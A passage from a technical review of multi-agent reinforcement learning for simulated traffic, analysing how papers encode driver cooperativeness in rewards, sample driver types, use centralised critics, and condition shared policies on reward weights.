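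$$-5\,b_{\text{prio}} - 5 ,$$

where $b_{\text{prio}}$ is 1 for a car on the main lane and 0 for a car on the ramp. The main-lane driver therefore loses 10 and the merging driver 5.

This contradicts the paper's explanation that the merging driver bears more responsibility because the main-lane car has right of way. Hu's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Designing Interaction-aware Prediction and Planning Models for Autonomous Driving*, repeats both the formula and the explanation, so a typesetting error in the paper is unlikely. A penalty of $5\,b_{\text{prio}} - 10$ would match the explanation. The printed formula gives the driver with priority more reason to avoid a crash, and so more reason to give way, than the driver without it.

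In the second stage of training, Hu and colleagues give each driver's own reward a weight of 0.7 and the joint reward a weight of 0.3. The joint reward includes the driver's own, so a driver's own reward has a total weight of 1 and every other driver's has 0.3. All drivers therefore have the same concern for others. Killing and colleagues criticise the reward for considering other vehicles only when the driver makes them brake hard or do something similar. This is true of each driver's own reward but overlooks the joint reward.

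### Whether a smaller prize makes a driver hurry

Hu and colleagues give a less cooperative driver a smaller final reward. They reason that, because of the discount factor, a smaller final reward encourages the driver to finish faster.

If the final reward were the only one, its size would not affect the best policy. A driver who finishes after $t$ steps receives a discounted reward of $\gamma^t R$, where $R$ is the final reward. With Hu and colleagues' $\gamma$ of 0.9, finishing after 20 steps is worth 35% as much as finishing after 10, whether $R$ is 5 or 20. Raising $R$ from 5 to 20 multiplies every outcome by four, which leaves their order unchanged.

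The size of the payment matters only in relation to the penalties. Consider a merging driver with two options, in a deliberately simplified model. Going now succeeds with probability $1 - p$ and ends in a collision, costing $C$, with probability $p$. Waiting for $\Delta$ steps is safe but delays the payment. Going is better when

$$(1-p)R - pC > \gamma^{\Delta} R, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < (1-\gamma^{\Delta})\,\frac{R}{R+C}.$$

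Hu and colleagues' drivers make five decisions a second, so a wait of 10 steps is 2 seconds, and $1 - 0.9^{10}$ is about 0.65. These are the highest collision risks at which going still pays:

| Driver type $b$ | Payment $R$ | Merging car ($C = 5$) | Main-lane car ($C = 10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (less cooperative) | 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 12.5 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 2 (very cooperative) | 20 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

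In this model the supposedly cooperative driver takes more risk to go first, because its loss from waiting grows by a larger factor than its loss from crashing. A merging driver at −2 loses 3.3 by waiting and 10 by crashing, while a driver at 2 loses 13 by waiting and 25 by crashing, counting the reward it misses.

The joint reward does not fix this. Delay lowers a driver's reward in proportion to that driver's own payment. If Hu and colleagues draw the types evenly, the other driver's payment averages 12.5, which counts as 3.75 at a weight of 0.3. A driver at −2 weighs that against its own payment of 5, and a driver at 2 weighs it against 20. These ratios correspond to social value orientation angles of about 37 and 11 degrees. By this calculation, the drivers with the lowest numbers care most, relative to themselves, about how long others wait.

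In Hu and colleagues' test scene, a merging car with a higher cooperativeness number slowed for longer and merged later, as they had intended.

The penalty for making other cars brake hard could account for this. Suppose that waiting incurs that penalty, for example because a car close behind has to brake. Waiting then has an extra cost $D$, and going pays when

$$p < \frac{(1-\gamma^{\Delta})R + D}{R+C}.$$

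With $D = 5$ and $C = 5$, the limit is 0.83 for a driver at −2 and 0.72 for a driver at 2, so the driver with the larger payment is now more cautious. The fixed penalty gives every driver the same extra reason to go, so it has the most effect on a driver with a small payment. The order of the two drivers reverses only if the expected penalty for waiting exceeds $(1-\gamma^{\Delta})C$, which is 3.3 here. If going incurs the penalty instead, because it forces the main-lane car to brake, the driver with the larger payment remains the less cautious one. A driver at −2 would then never go, and a driver at 2 would go at risks up to 0.32.

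One weakness of this explanation is that the scene has one car on each road, so there is no car behind the merging car. The policy may have learned the habit in training, where it shared the road with seven other cars, and carried it over. The penalty for sudden braking near the merge point could also reduce the reward for waiting, but it is small, at 1 per brake. The trained policy may also not be close to the best one for its reward, in which case no calculation from the reward will predict its behaviour exactly. Training versions without each penalty would help to decide between these explanations, but Hu and colleagues did not do this.

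### Weighting the other driver's outcome

A safer design is to give the other driver's outcome its own weight, as Killing and colleagues do. The same change would work for the merge. Suppose every driver receives a reward of 12.5 for finishing, and a driver of cooperativeness $c$ weights its own reward by $1-c$ and the other driver's by $c$. In the two-option model, one of the two drivers has to finish 10 steps late. The highest risk at which the merging driver goes first is then 0.47 at $c = 0$, 0.22 at $c = 0.3$ and 0 at $c = 0.5$, so it falls as $c$ rises without any other penalty.

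Many recent systems have no weight for cooperativeness. In *TerraTransfer* (2026), each driver's reward is a weighted sum of terms such as reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, comfort and speed, with new weights sampled for each episode. Sisask et al. use eight terms, all of which concern the driver's own car. The drivers differ in style, but none of the terms rewards a driver for letting another make progress. As Knox and colleagues point out, an outcome omitted from a reward has no direct effect on it.

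Drivers trained in this way still yield to avoid crashing, but the reward does not determine which one yields. Sisask et al. set up 63 encounters in which a main-road car and a side-road car would collide if both held their speed. None ended in a collision, and the main-road car yielded in 59% of them. Hiding the side road's give-way line changed the outcome only once. A designer who wants one driver to yield more than another therefore needs an incentive beyond avoiding collisions.

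Even an explicit weight needs testing, because drivers can respond to it unevenly. Sisask et al. varied the penalty for hitting the edge of the road between 0 and 1. Drivers with very low values left the road more often, but above about 0.25 the value made no difference. They also found that the policy sometimes avoided the penalty for crossing a red stop line by driving round the line in the oncoming lane, because the line covered only the lane entering the junction.

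Knox and colleagues' checks include looking for such loopholes, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a manual search impractical in something as complex as driving. The review found no comprehensive alternative. Checking a single number is easier. *CounterPlay* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, though its purpose is to find ways out of a bad situation. The researchers restore the simulator to a saved moment, change only one driver's style weights, and rerun the episode with the same policy. The other drivers still react to what happens. Each rerun uses the same random draws, so a difference in outcome is less likely to be due to chance.

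To check a cooperativeness weight, a researcher could replay many saved encounters at several values of the weight and record who goes first and how long the driver waits. If drivers with higher values do not wait more often, the weight has the wrong sign or another term outweighs it. The test should include encounters with and without a car close behind the driver, because the merging reward may change direction between these cases.

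## Drawing a new value for each driver and keeping it private

A weight in the reward produces a variety of drivers only if different cars carry different weights during training. Killing and colleagues, for the narrow street, and Hu and colleagues, for the merge, arrange this in nearly the same way:

1. When the simulator resets, it draws a driver type at random for each vehicle.
2. It keeps each type fixed until the episode ends.
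3. At every decision, a vehicle's policy receives that vehicle's observation and type, but no other vehicle's type.
4. The simulator computes each vehicle's reward with that vehicle's own type.
5. It stores all the types in the training record, where the critic can use them. The critic is a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come.

In busier simulations, each car's value is drawn when the car appears. *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulates roundabouts and junctions that start with up to 40 cars, and a new car enters whenever one finishes or crashes. Each new car gets its own value and keeps it until it leaves.

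If the simulator drew a new type at every step, a driver's total reward would be close to that of an average driver, and an observer who watched the car for three seconds would learn nothing about its type in the next three. A constant value also makes the critic's learning more stable, according to Chung, Oh and colleagues, who simulate pedestrians in *MAC-ID*. Their users can still change a pedestrian's value at any moment after training.

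### Uniform on which scale?

Killing and colleagues draw the weight $c$ uniformly between 0 and 0.5. Hu and colleagues pick a number between −2 and 2 at random, without naming the distribution. Chung and colleagues use the same limits for the weight a pedestrian puts on the average reward of other pedestrians within 5 m, relative to a weight of 1 on its own reward. The first weight is the tangent of the social value orientation angle, so the angle can be anywhere from about −63 to 63 degrees. The negative half of the range describes pedestrians who gain when others do worse.

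A uniform draw on one scale is not uniform on another. If $c$ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, about 59% of drivers have an angle below 22.5 degrees, whereas a uniform draw between 0 and 45 degrees puts 50% below that angle. The ranges are easier to compare by asking, as before, whether a driver would lose 2 seconds to save another driver 5, which requires an angle above 21.8 degrees.

| Who draws | Distribution | Share who would lose 2 s to save the other 5 s |
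|---|---|---|
| Killing and colleagues | $c$ uniform, 0 to 0.5 | 43% |
| Peng and colleagues, early trial | angle uniform, 0° to 90° | 76% |
| Peng and colleagues, fixed comparison | angle normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | almost none |
| Chung and colleagues | weight between −2 and 2 | 40%, if the draw is uniform |
| Hu and colleagues | type between −2 and 2 | not defined |

These shares assume one other road user nearby and that the 0.1 is in radians. Nobody seems to have chosen a range with this question in mind, yet the share varies from almost no drivers to three in four.

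For scripted traffic that follows the Cooperative IDM, the answer depends on where the cars are. If a simulator draws the cooperation level uniformly between 0 and 1, the share of drivers who yield at a given moment is

$$1 - \frac{TTM_b}{TTM_a},$$

where $TTM_b$ is the ramp car's time to the merge point and $TTM_a$ the main-lane driver's. With the ramp car 3 seconds away and the main-lane driver 4, a quarter of drivers yield. With the ramp car 1 second away, three quarters do. This is a convenient property for training, since a ramp car that is ahead by any ordinary margin meets some drivers who yield and some who don't.

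### A game in which each driver knows only its own type

The simulator has every driver's type, but a policy trained with all of them as input would also need them on the road, where nothing supplies them. In *Learning to Model Diverse Driving Behaviors in Highly Interactive Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained an autonomous car on narrow roads and deliberately left each simulated car's personality out of the policy's input, although it was available.

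Game theorists call this a game of incomplete information. The economist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse such games in 1967 and 1968. In his account, chance first draws a *type* for each player from a distribution that everybody knows. Each player learns only its own type and chooses the action with the best average result over the types the others might have. A strategy therefore assigns an action to each type, as does a policy conditioned on the driver's own type. The simulated driver is not given the distribution as an input, but it meets other types as often as the simulator draws them, so training fits its behaviour to those frequencies.

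A small example shows how much depends on the distribution. Two drivers meet on a narrow street, and each decides once whether to go or wait. A driver who gets through while the other waits gains 1, and the one who waits gains nothing. If both wait, neither gains anything. If both go, they crash and each loses 1. Each driver weights its own result by $1-c$ and the other's by $c$. If the other driver goes with probability $q$, going is worth $(1-q)(1-c) - q$ and waiting is worth $qc$, so going is better when

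$$c < 1 - 2q .$$

Now let the simulator draw $c$ uniformly between 0 and $m$, and let everybody follow the same rule, which is to go if $c$ is below some threshold $c^*$. Then $q = c^*/m$, and the rule is consistent when

$$c^* = \frac{m}{m+2} .$$

For $m = 0.5$ the threshold is 0.2, and 40% of drivers go. For $m = 1$ it is 0.33, and 33% go. A driver with $c = 0.25$ should therefore wait in the first population and go in the second, although its preferences are the same in both. The example leaves out that real drivers decide many times and watch each other in between, but it shows that a policy trained on one range of types depends on that range.

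If every car in an episode has the same value, that value is no longer private, because an egoist knows that it faces another egoist. If both always go, they crash every time, and the only rule they can both follow without either gaining by deviating is to go half the time. With independent draws between 0 and 0.5, by contrast, an egoist always goes. Training on shared values also leaves out the pairings that matter most on the road, such as a selfish driver with an accommodating one.

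Giving every driver the same value is less harmful in a test, but it changes what the test measures. In Peng and colleagues' early trial, each car had its own random angle in training, but all cars had the same angle in testing. The success rate peaked at a particular angle, which is the best value for a whole population but may not be the best for one car in mixed traffic.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

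When $c$ is drawn from a narrow range, the policy learns behaviour suited to a narrow group of drivers. In the example, drawing $c$ between 0 and 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.048, so a driver at 0.1 learns to wait. Among drivers drawn from 0 to 0.5, 40% of whom go, that driver would do better to go. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier methods overfit in this way because the background traffic has a single fixed level of cooperation. They report that an autonomous car trained among varied personalities performs better.

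A wide range of $c$ includes drivers who are hard to learn from. Two drivers with $c$ above 0.5 would each rather the other went first. Peng and colleagues trained cars to maximise only the average reward of cars within 10 m. In four of their five environments, between 57% and 72% of these cars reached their destinations. In the fifth, a cramped car park where drivers must often reverse to make room, only 6% did, compared with 61% of cars trained on their own reward. All the cars in that test had the same extreme objective, so it doesn't show what a few altruists would do in ordinary traffic.

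Drivers at the other end of the scale want others to fail. Chung and colleagues tested crowds of 50 pedestrians. When every value lay between −2 and −1.33, 41% reached their goals with fewer than ten collisions, compared with 64% when every value lay between 1.33 and 2. They suggest that hostile pedestrians are still useful in training because encounters with them make the policy explore more. In support, they report that pedestrians with values from 0.67 to 1.33 succeeded 62.5% of the time, against 53.7% for pedestrians trained only on their own reward. Pedestrians with values just below and just above 0 are a fairer comparison, and they succeeded 55.1% and 58.4% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from being cooperative in the test rather than from having met hostile pedestrians in training.

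A wider range also makes the encounters that need the most practice rarer. With independent draws between 0 and 0.5, two drivers who are both below 0.1 meet in 4% of episodes. Between 0 and 1, they meet in 1%. A designer can compensate by drawing the difficult pairings more often, but the policy is then trained as if they were more common than they are.

### Letting training choose the distribution

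Coordinated Policy Optimization, proposed by Peng and colleagues, does not require choosing a range by hand. Each car draws an angle $\varphi$ from a normal distribution whose mean starts at 0 and whose standard deviation starts at 0.1. The car learns from a mixture of how much better than expected its action turned out for itself, weighted by $\cos\varphi$, and for its neighbours, weighted by $\sin\varphi$.

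After each round of policy updates, the algorithm also adjusts the mean and the standard deviation, which together are called $\Phi$, in whichever direction raises the reward of all the cars on the road. It finds that direction with the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\Phi J = \nabla_{\theta'} J \cdot \nabla_\Phi \theta' .$$

Here $J$ is the reward of the whole population and $\theta'$ is the policy's weights after the update. The first factor is how the population's reward changes with the policy, and the second is how the update changes with the distribution of angles. If caring more about neighbours changes the policy in a way that raises the population's reward, the mean angle rises.

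This happened in all five environments, at different speeds, while the standard deviation shrank. At the junction without traffic lights, 79% of cars reached their destinations, against 70% when the distribution stayed at its starting values and 60% when each car trained on its own reward. The size of the gain is uncertain in the other environments. At the toll gate, Peng and colleagues reported 86% for their method, but *MetaDrive Multi-agent Environment Benchmark Results*, a separate set of runs on version 0.2.5 of the same simulator, reports 27%, with a standard deviation of 26 points. In those runs, the method came first in three of the six environments.

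It is doubtful whether this method produces different types of driver at all. In the early trial, the policy received its own angle as an extra input. For the full method, Peng and colleagues list the policy's inputs as the car's own motion, directions to its destination and 72 distance readings, and the angle is not among them. If that list is complete, two cars in the same position behave alike whatever angles they have drawn. The network learns from the average of the two weights, which for a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is

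$$\mathbb{E}[\cos\varphi] = e^{-\sigma^2/2}\cos\mu, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\sin\varphi] = e^{-\sigma^2/2}\sin\mu .$$

At $\sigma = 0.1$ the common factor is 0.995. Apart from the algorithm's limit on the size of each update, the policy is then learning to drive like a single driver with angle $\mu$.

On this account, a fixed distribution centred on 0 should give almost the same drivers as training each car on its own reward, yet their success rates at the toll gate were 60% and 83% respectively. The random weights may have made learning noisier, or the two training programs may have differed in some other way.

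In either case, the method is a poor source of varied drivers because its standard deviation shrinks as it searches for the level of cooperativeness that makes traffic flow best. A designer who wants an autonomous car to cope with unfamiliar drivers needs a spread that stays wide.

### A critic that receives every driver's type

The values have to stay private only in the policy's inputs, because only the policy is used on the road. The critic is used only during training, so it can receive any information in the simulator. Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution, and this kind of critic a centralised critic.

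Giving the critic the other driver's type makes learning less noisy. In the narrow-street example with $c$ between 0 and 0.5, an egoist who goes gets +1 in 60% of encounters and −1 in 40%. Without the type, the critic can at best predict the average of 0.2, so it is off by 0.8 or 1.2 in every encounter. With the type, it can predict each result exactly.

Killing and colleagues built their training method, Discrete Asymmetric Soft Actor-Critic, around this difference. "Discrete" refers to the choice among three manoeuvres, and "asymmetric" to the different inputs given to the policy (the actor) and the critic. "Soft" means that drivers earn a small bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable, which encourages them to try alternatives. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

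The policy's input, $o$, is what the car's sensors detect plus the car's own type and controls. The critic's input, $s$, adds the oncoming car's cooperativeness, steering angle and acceleration. Training repeats these steps:

1. The cars drive with the current policy, and the program stores each transition: $s$, $o$, the action $a$, the reward $r$, and the next state and observation, $s'$ and $o'$.
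2. It draws a random batch of stored transitions and computes a target for each one,
$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid o')\left[\,Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid o')\,\right],$$
where $Q(s',a')$ is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come after action $a'$. If the episode has ended, the target is just $r$. The estimate comes from an older copy of the critic, refreshed at intervals, so that the target doesn't move with every update.
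3. It adjusts the critic to bring $Q(s,a)$ closer to $y$.
4. It turns the critic's estimates into probabilities,
$$\pi^B(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}},$$
and adjusts the policy to bring $\pi(\cdot \mid o)$ closer to $\pi^B(\cdot \mid s)$. It does this twice for every update of the critic.

In step 2, the policy computes the probabilities of the next action from $o'$ alone. The critic therefore estimates the value of continuing as a driver who does not know the other driver's type, even though the critic receives that type as an input.

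Step 4 is where the policy has to manage without the hidden information. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^B) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi^B(a \mid s)} ,$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are equal. One observation can go with many different states, because the other driver could be of any type. Minimising the average divergence over all of them gives

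$$\pi(a \mid o) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,Q(s,a) \mid o\,]}{\alpha}\right).$$

The policy averages the *values* over the hidden types and then chooses, as a player in Harsanyi's game does. Suppose the other driver is equally likely to yield or not, and going is worth 8 if the other yields and −8 if not, while pulling over is worth 4 either way. The average value of going is 0, so with $\alpha = 1$ the policy goes 1.8% of the time.

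The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. Killing and colleagues compare step 4 to behavioural cloning, or imitating an expert. Ordinary cloning minimises the divergence with the order reversed, which averages the *probabilities*. Following the informed critic would mean going 98% of the time against a yielding driver and almost never against the other, so an imitator that can't distinguish them would go 49% of the time and crash in half of those attempts.

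The averages come from stored encounters, some of which involve earlier versions of the policy, so the frequencies the policy learns are slightly out of date, as in any method that reuses old experience.

In self-play on the narrow street, the full method got through 99.1% of the time, against 97.1% for a similar method without a centralised critic. Killing and colleagues attribute the improvement to the centralised critic and the bonus for unpredictability. But the full method also trains a separate policy network, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the critic's extra inputs. Testing a version with a separate policy network but no access to the other driver's type would have shown this.

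Hu and colleagues use two critics. One receives only what the driver knows, including its own type, and estimates that driver's reward. The other receives the full state, all the actions $\mathbf{a}$ and all the types $\mathbf{b}$, and estimates the joint reward. The joint reward makes it hard to assign credit, since the total can be high even if a particular driver contributed nothing. This problem can be serious. When Peng and colleagues rewarded each car with the average reward of everyone on the road, no car reached its destination in any environment.

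The second critic deals with it by comparing what driver $n$ did with what that driver might have done instead:

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid o^n, b^n)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{a}^{-n}, a'), \mathbf{b}) .$$

The sum covers each action driver $n$ could take, weighted by its probability, while the other drivers' actions $\mathbf{a}^{-n}$ and everyone's types stay the same. Suppose a merging driver slows with probability 0.25 and otherwise holds its speed, and the critic estimates a joint reward of 20 for slowing and 10 for holding speed. The weighted average is 12.5, so slowing scores +7.5 and holding speed scores −2.5, and training makes slowing more likely. Only the second stage of training uses this critic, and Hu and colleagues did not test that stage without it.

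A centralised critic doesn't always help. When Peng and colleagues gave the critic nearby cars' states and actions, success fell in four of five environments, including from 71% to 64% at the roundabout. It rose only at the junction, from 60% to 68%. They suspect that the set of nearby cars changes too often for the critic's input to be consistent. The narrow street only ever has one other car, which probably explains much of the difference. Their critics also did not receive the other cars' angles, so the test is weak evidence about the value of knowing types.

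### What hiding the number leaves exposed

In self-play, all drivers run the same network, trained with the same reward formula over the same range of types. A driver's type is therefore almost the only thing the others don't know about how it makes decisions, and each driver can learn to rely on the others behaving as it would in their place.

In the narrow-street example, a driver with $c = 0.1$ goes because it has learned that only 40% of other drivers go. On a street where 70% of human drivers go, going is worth $0.3 \times 0.9 - 0.7 = -0.43$, while waiting is worth 0.07. The driver can make this mistake even after practising against every value of $c$, because all those opponents used the same threshold.

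Killing and colleagues checked for this by pairing policies trained separately from different random seeds. The success rate barely changed, at 99.05% against 99.09%, and results varied less across extreme pairings of cooperativeness. They suggest that one policy often makes up for the other's weakness, whereas two copies of the same policy have the same weakness at the same moment. This is evidence that the results don't depend on accidents of a single training run. It is weaker evidence that the policies would work with human drivers, since the separately trained policies still shared a reward, range of types and training method.

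Driving among cars that were not trained the same way is a harder test. Peng and colleagues replaced some of the trained cars with rule-based ones that use the IDM and a lane-change model. For cars trained on their own reward, replacing a quarter of the traffic cut success at the toll gate from 83% to 44%. Cars trained with Coordinated Policy Optimization stayed at 86%. In the car park, however, their success fell from 65% to 39% when three quarters of the traffic was rule-based, below the 50% success rate of cars trained on their own reward. Peng and colleagues attribute the robustness at the toll gate to the random angles, but those angles vary so little that the higher average concern for neighbours is at least as likely a cause.

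Policies can also depend on traffic density. At the roundabout and the junction, cars trained on their own reward did worse in light traffic than in the dense traffic they had trained in, although light traffic should be easier.

Killing and colleagues also hide when the other driver will next make a decision. After each decision, the simulator draws an interval of 4, 5 or 6 time steps with equal probability, each step lasting a twentieth of a second, and the car continues the chosen manoeuvre until the interval ends. If both cars always decided at the same instant, or took strict turns, a policy could learn to depend on that timing. With random intervals, only about one in five of a driver's decisions coincide with one by the other car, and the driver cannot tell which ones.

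The simulator redraws this quantity after every decision, so a driver has no lasting value to infer, and Killing and colleagues do not list it among the critic's extra inputs. The policy can only allow for a late response. In the longest interval, 0.3 seconds, two cars approaching each other, each at 8 m/s, close the gap by 4.8 m, so the policy learns to leave about that much margin. If a human driver looks away for a full second at the same speeds, the gap shrinks by 16 m.

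## Training one policy to behave differently for different values

Researchers train one network that receives the driver's cooperativeness as an extra input. Every simulated car adds to this network's experience, and the network has to learn a skill such as steering around a parked car only once. If each driver type had its own network, each network would learn from only a share of the traffic. Cooperativeness is also continuous, so there is no natural number of types, and eleven evenly spaced values would need eleven networks.

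Drivers who share a network need the extra input because they would otherwise behave alike, as Bacchiani, Molinari and Patander (2019) point out in *Microscopic Traffic Simulation by Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### Adding the value or multiplying by it

The simplest method, concatenation, appends the value $c$ to the list of numbers in the observation $o$. The first layer of the network then computes

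$$h = f(Wo + uc + b),$$

where $W$, $u$ and $b$ are learned and $f$ is a fixed non-linear function. Each hidden unit's input shifts by an amount that depends only on $c$, whatever is happening on the road.

The alternative is feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which uses the value to scale the hidden units as well as shift them:

$$h' = (1 + s(c)) \odot h + t(c).$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are learned functions, and $\odot$ means that each unit has its own scaling factor.

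Suppose one unit measures how many seconds the driver is delaying another car, and its value is 5 when a car is waiting and 0 on an empty road. With $s(c) = c$ and no shift, setting $c = 0.5$ raises the 5 to $5 \times (1 + 0.5) = 7.5$ and leaves the 0 unchanged. Adding $5c$ instead also gives 7.5 when a car is waiting, but it gives 2.5 on an empty road, which later layers must learn to cancel. Scaling suits cooperativeness because the reward multiplies the other driver's progress by $c$. A network with several layers can approximate the same product when $c$ is concatenated to its input, so the methods differ in how easily the network learns it.

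In practice, the difference between FiLM and concatenation seems to be small. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, trained simulated drivers in two roles, with one input that gave each driver its role. The drivers scored 99.41% with FiLM, 99.35% with concatenation, and 99.18% without the role input. The first two scores each varied by about 0.08 points between training runs, so the gap between them may be due to chance.

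### Learning to drive, then to negotiate

Hu and colleagues' merging network, IDAS, has five inputs: the driver type, the road's priority, the car's own state (speed, acceleration and distance to the merge point), the driver's lane, and the other lane. Each lane is represented as a strip reaching 100 m ahead and 100 m behind in half-metre cells, and each cell records whether a car is there and how fast it is moving relative to the driver. The two strips add up to 1,600 numbers, so training has to pick out the effect of the single number that gives the driver type.

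The rule that removes unsuitable actions, mentioned earlier, makes this easier. Hu and colleagues build it from three filters called masks, any of which can forbid an action:

- The kinematic mask keeps acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s². Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stays within 1 m/s³ because an ordinary action can change acceleration by at most 0.2 m/s² at each of the five decisions a second.
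- The traffic-rule mask enforces the speed limit, except that a merging car may exceed it within 100 m of the merge point.
- The safety mask uses the IDM to cap acceleration according to the gap to the car ahead.

The policy can also brake hard at 4 m/s², which is necessary because ordinary braking takes two seconds to increase from 0 to 2 m/s².

The masks are the same for every driver type, which limits how much the types can differ. With the IDM settings used earlier, a car travelling at 5 m/s, 10 m behind another, cannot speed up even if its driver is the least cooperative type. Uncooperative drivers in this system therefore cannot tailgate, and a driver's type mainly affects how it deals with cars on the other road.

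Training uses a two-stage form of curriculum learning. For 20,000 episodes, one learner drives among the rule-following robot cars described earlier. Then eight learners, all starting from the resulting policy, drive together for 50,000 episodes. This order makes sense for a conditioned policy because the other cars behave predictably in the first stage, so changes in the learner's results come from its own actions and type.

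To test the curriculum, Hu and colleagues trained a version for 70,000 episodes without the first stage. It succeeded in 77 of 100 merges, and in 23 every car got through without a penalty. The full method scored 100 and 95 on the same measures, and a hand-written rule scored 94 and 57. As in the earlier comparison, the fully trained policy drove the surrounding cars, which exaggerates the gap somewhat. Eight cars learning together from scratch also have no settled convention about who goes first, and the robot cars supply one.

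### Changing the clock to change the driver

Bacchiani and colleagues varied behaviour without putting a driver type into the reward. They trained cars on a single-lane roundabout with three entries, where each car could accelerate, brake or hold its speed. A car received +1 for reaching its exit and −1 for crashing or running out of time, with small penalties for cutting in and following too closely. The network received images of the 50 m square around the car and four numbers: the car's speed, its target speed, the distance left, and the fraction of the time limit used.

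During training, that fraction tracked how much of the time limit had passed, and cars learned to hurry as it approached 1. After training, the time limit no longer mattered, so the researchers replaced the fraction with a constant of their choice and fixed the distance to an imaginary goal. A driver behaves as if it were nearly late when the constant is 0.9, and as if it had time to give way when the constant is 0.1.

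Bacchiani and colleagues tested each setting over 5,000 episodes, among six cars with random settings. As the constant rose, the car drove faster on average and crashed more often. The trend continued for values below 0 and above 1, which never occur in training.

This shows that changing one input can change a shared network's driving style, but this input measures impatience, not cooperativeness. The reward has no term for other cars' progress, so the input cannot be converted into a social value orientation angle. An impatient driver yields less and takes more risks. Raising the target speed, by contrast, made cars faster without causing more crashes.

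The success outside the training range is also only weak evidence that a policy would extrapolate well on other inputs. More time pressure always gives a driver more reason to hurry, so that pattern is easy to extend. The weight $c$ on the narrow street is different, because above 0.5 each driver would rather the other went first. Training only on values up to 0.5 includes no drivers with that preference.

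Bacchiani and colleagues also found that cars did not learn to hurry when the network did not receive the distance to the goal, even though it received images of the road. An input can change behaviour only if the network also has the information needed to link that input to the reward.

### From one number to a vector of reward weights

Later systems replace the single number with a list of reward weights, one for each thing the driver cares about. The best-known example is a policy trained in GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes training this one policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years of experience, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and a shared network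 computes all their actions in a single pass.

At the start of each episode, GIGAFLOW randomises:

- the weights for collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, reversing and crossing red lights, among others;
- the vehicle's size, from roughly a pedestrian's footprint to 7 m long;
- how strongly the vehicle responds to throttle and steering, and its top speed and acceleration;
- the driver's goals, and the timing of the traffic lights.

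Each driver receives its own weights and vehicle characteristics as inputs. Small networks encode each kind of input, and the policy concatenates the results. A driver also observes the position, size and speed of nearby road users, but not their goals, accelerations or weights. Some of the resulting drivers are cautious, some tend to run red lights, and a rare few will drive against traffic. Changing a driver's weights after training changes its style without retraining.

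A weight's effect also depends on the situations the simulator creates. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limit red lights to ten seconds because discounting future rewards makes drivers impatient. If the wait were long enough, even a driver with a large penalty for running a red light could gain by running it, so the same penalty could produce a driver who obeys short lights but runs long ones.

As in the other recent systems described earlier, none of the weights concerns another driver's progress, although adding one would be simple in principle.

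Random weights alone do not produce every kind of bad driver, because even the reckless drivers in this system are skilled. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a policy that stays safe when other drivers do not cooperate, so they also impair some of the simulated drivers. Up to 5% occasionally cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. The impaired drivers receive no input revealing their fault, and the training algorithm discards their experience, so the policy learns to cope with them without learning to imitate them.

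One policy beat the previous best results on three benchmarks with no further training. On nuPlan, which is based on recorded city driving, it scored 93.8 out of 100, against about 92 for the best earlier planners. On Waymax, which uses scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed the collisions and judged that the policy was at fault in five of them and could have avoided those five.

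They also report 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents, in traffic where every car was a copy of the policy, with its weights set to prioritise safety and with less random noise than in training. This is evidence of how well careful copies drive together, but weak evidence of how the policy copes with uncooperative drivers.

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, use the same kind of conditioning in a simulator from the company Applied Intuition. Each driver observes its own reward weights and four coefficients for its acceleration, steering and speed. Wu and colleagues worry that a policy trained only among copies of itself may settle into symmetrical habits that work only with those copies, so they add cars that follow fixed rules, including IDM cars with a default, an assertive or a cautious style. These cars may switch style mid-episode, which breaks the usual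 assumption that a driver's type stays fixed.

The policy scored 94.19 on nuPlan. On InterPlan, which adds construction zones, accident sites and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes, it scored 70.87, against 63.66 for the best earlier planner, which is rule-based. Wu and colleagues criticise that planner because no single setting of it does well on both benchmarks. But they also set their policy's reward weights and vehicle coefficients for each benchmark. If those values differ, their policy also uses benchmark-specific settings, though neither planner needs retraining to change them. The scores reflect the whole system, including its varied maps and rule-based cars, so they do not show how much the conditioning contributed.

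Wu and colleagues also trained five policies on different sets of maps and tested each on maps from the other sources. A policy trained on five synthetic towns scored 0.720 for realism, and the best policy, trained on hundreds of thousands of Waymo scenes, scored 0.731. They credit the randomisation of drivers and vehicles for this. But all five policies were trained with the same randomisation, so the experiment shows only that the choice of maps made little difference.

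*TerraTransfer*, from the same company, adapts a conditioned policy to drive from camera images. The researchers first trained the policy in TerraZero for 2.4 billion km, which took 96 hours on 16 GPUs. They then froze it and trained an image network to replace the parts that process the road and other cars, so that the camera version chose the same actions as the original. The part that processes the car's own state, including its reward weights, stayed the same, so in principle a designer could still adjust the car's driving style.

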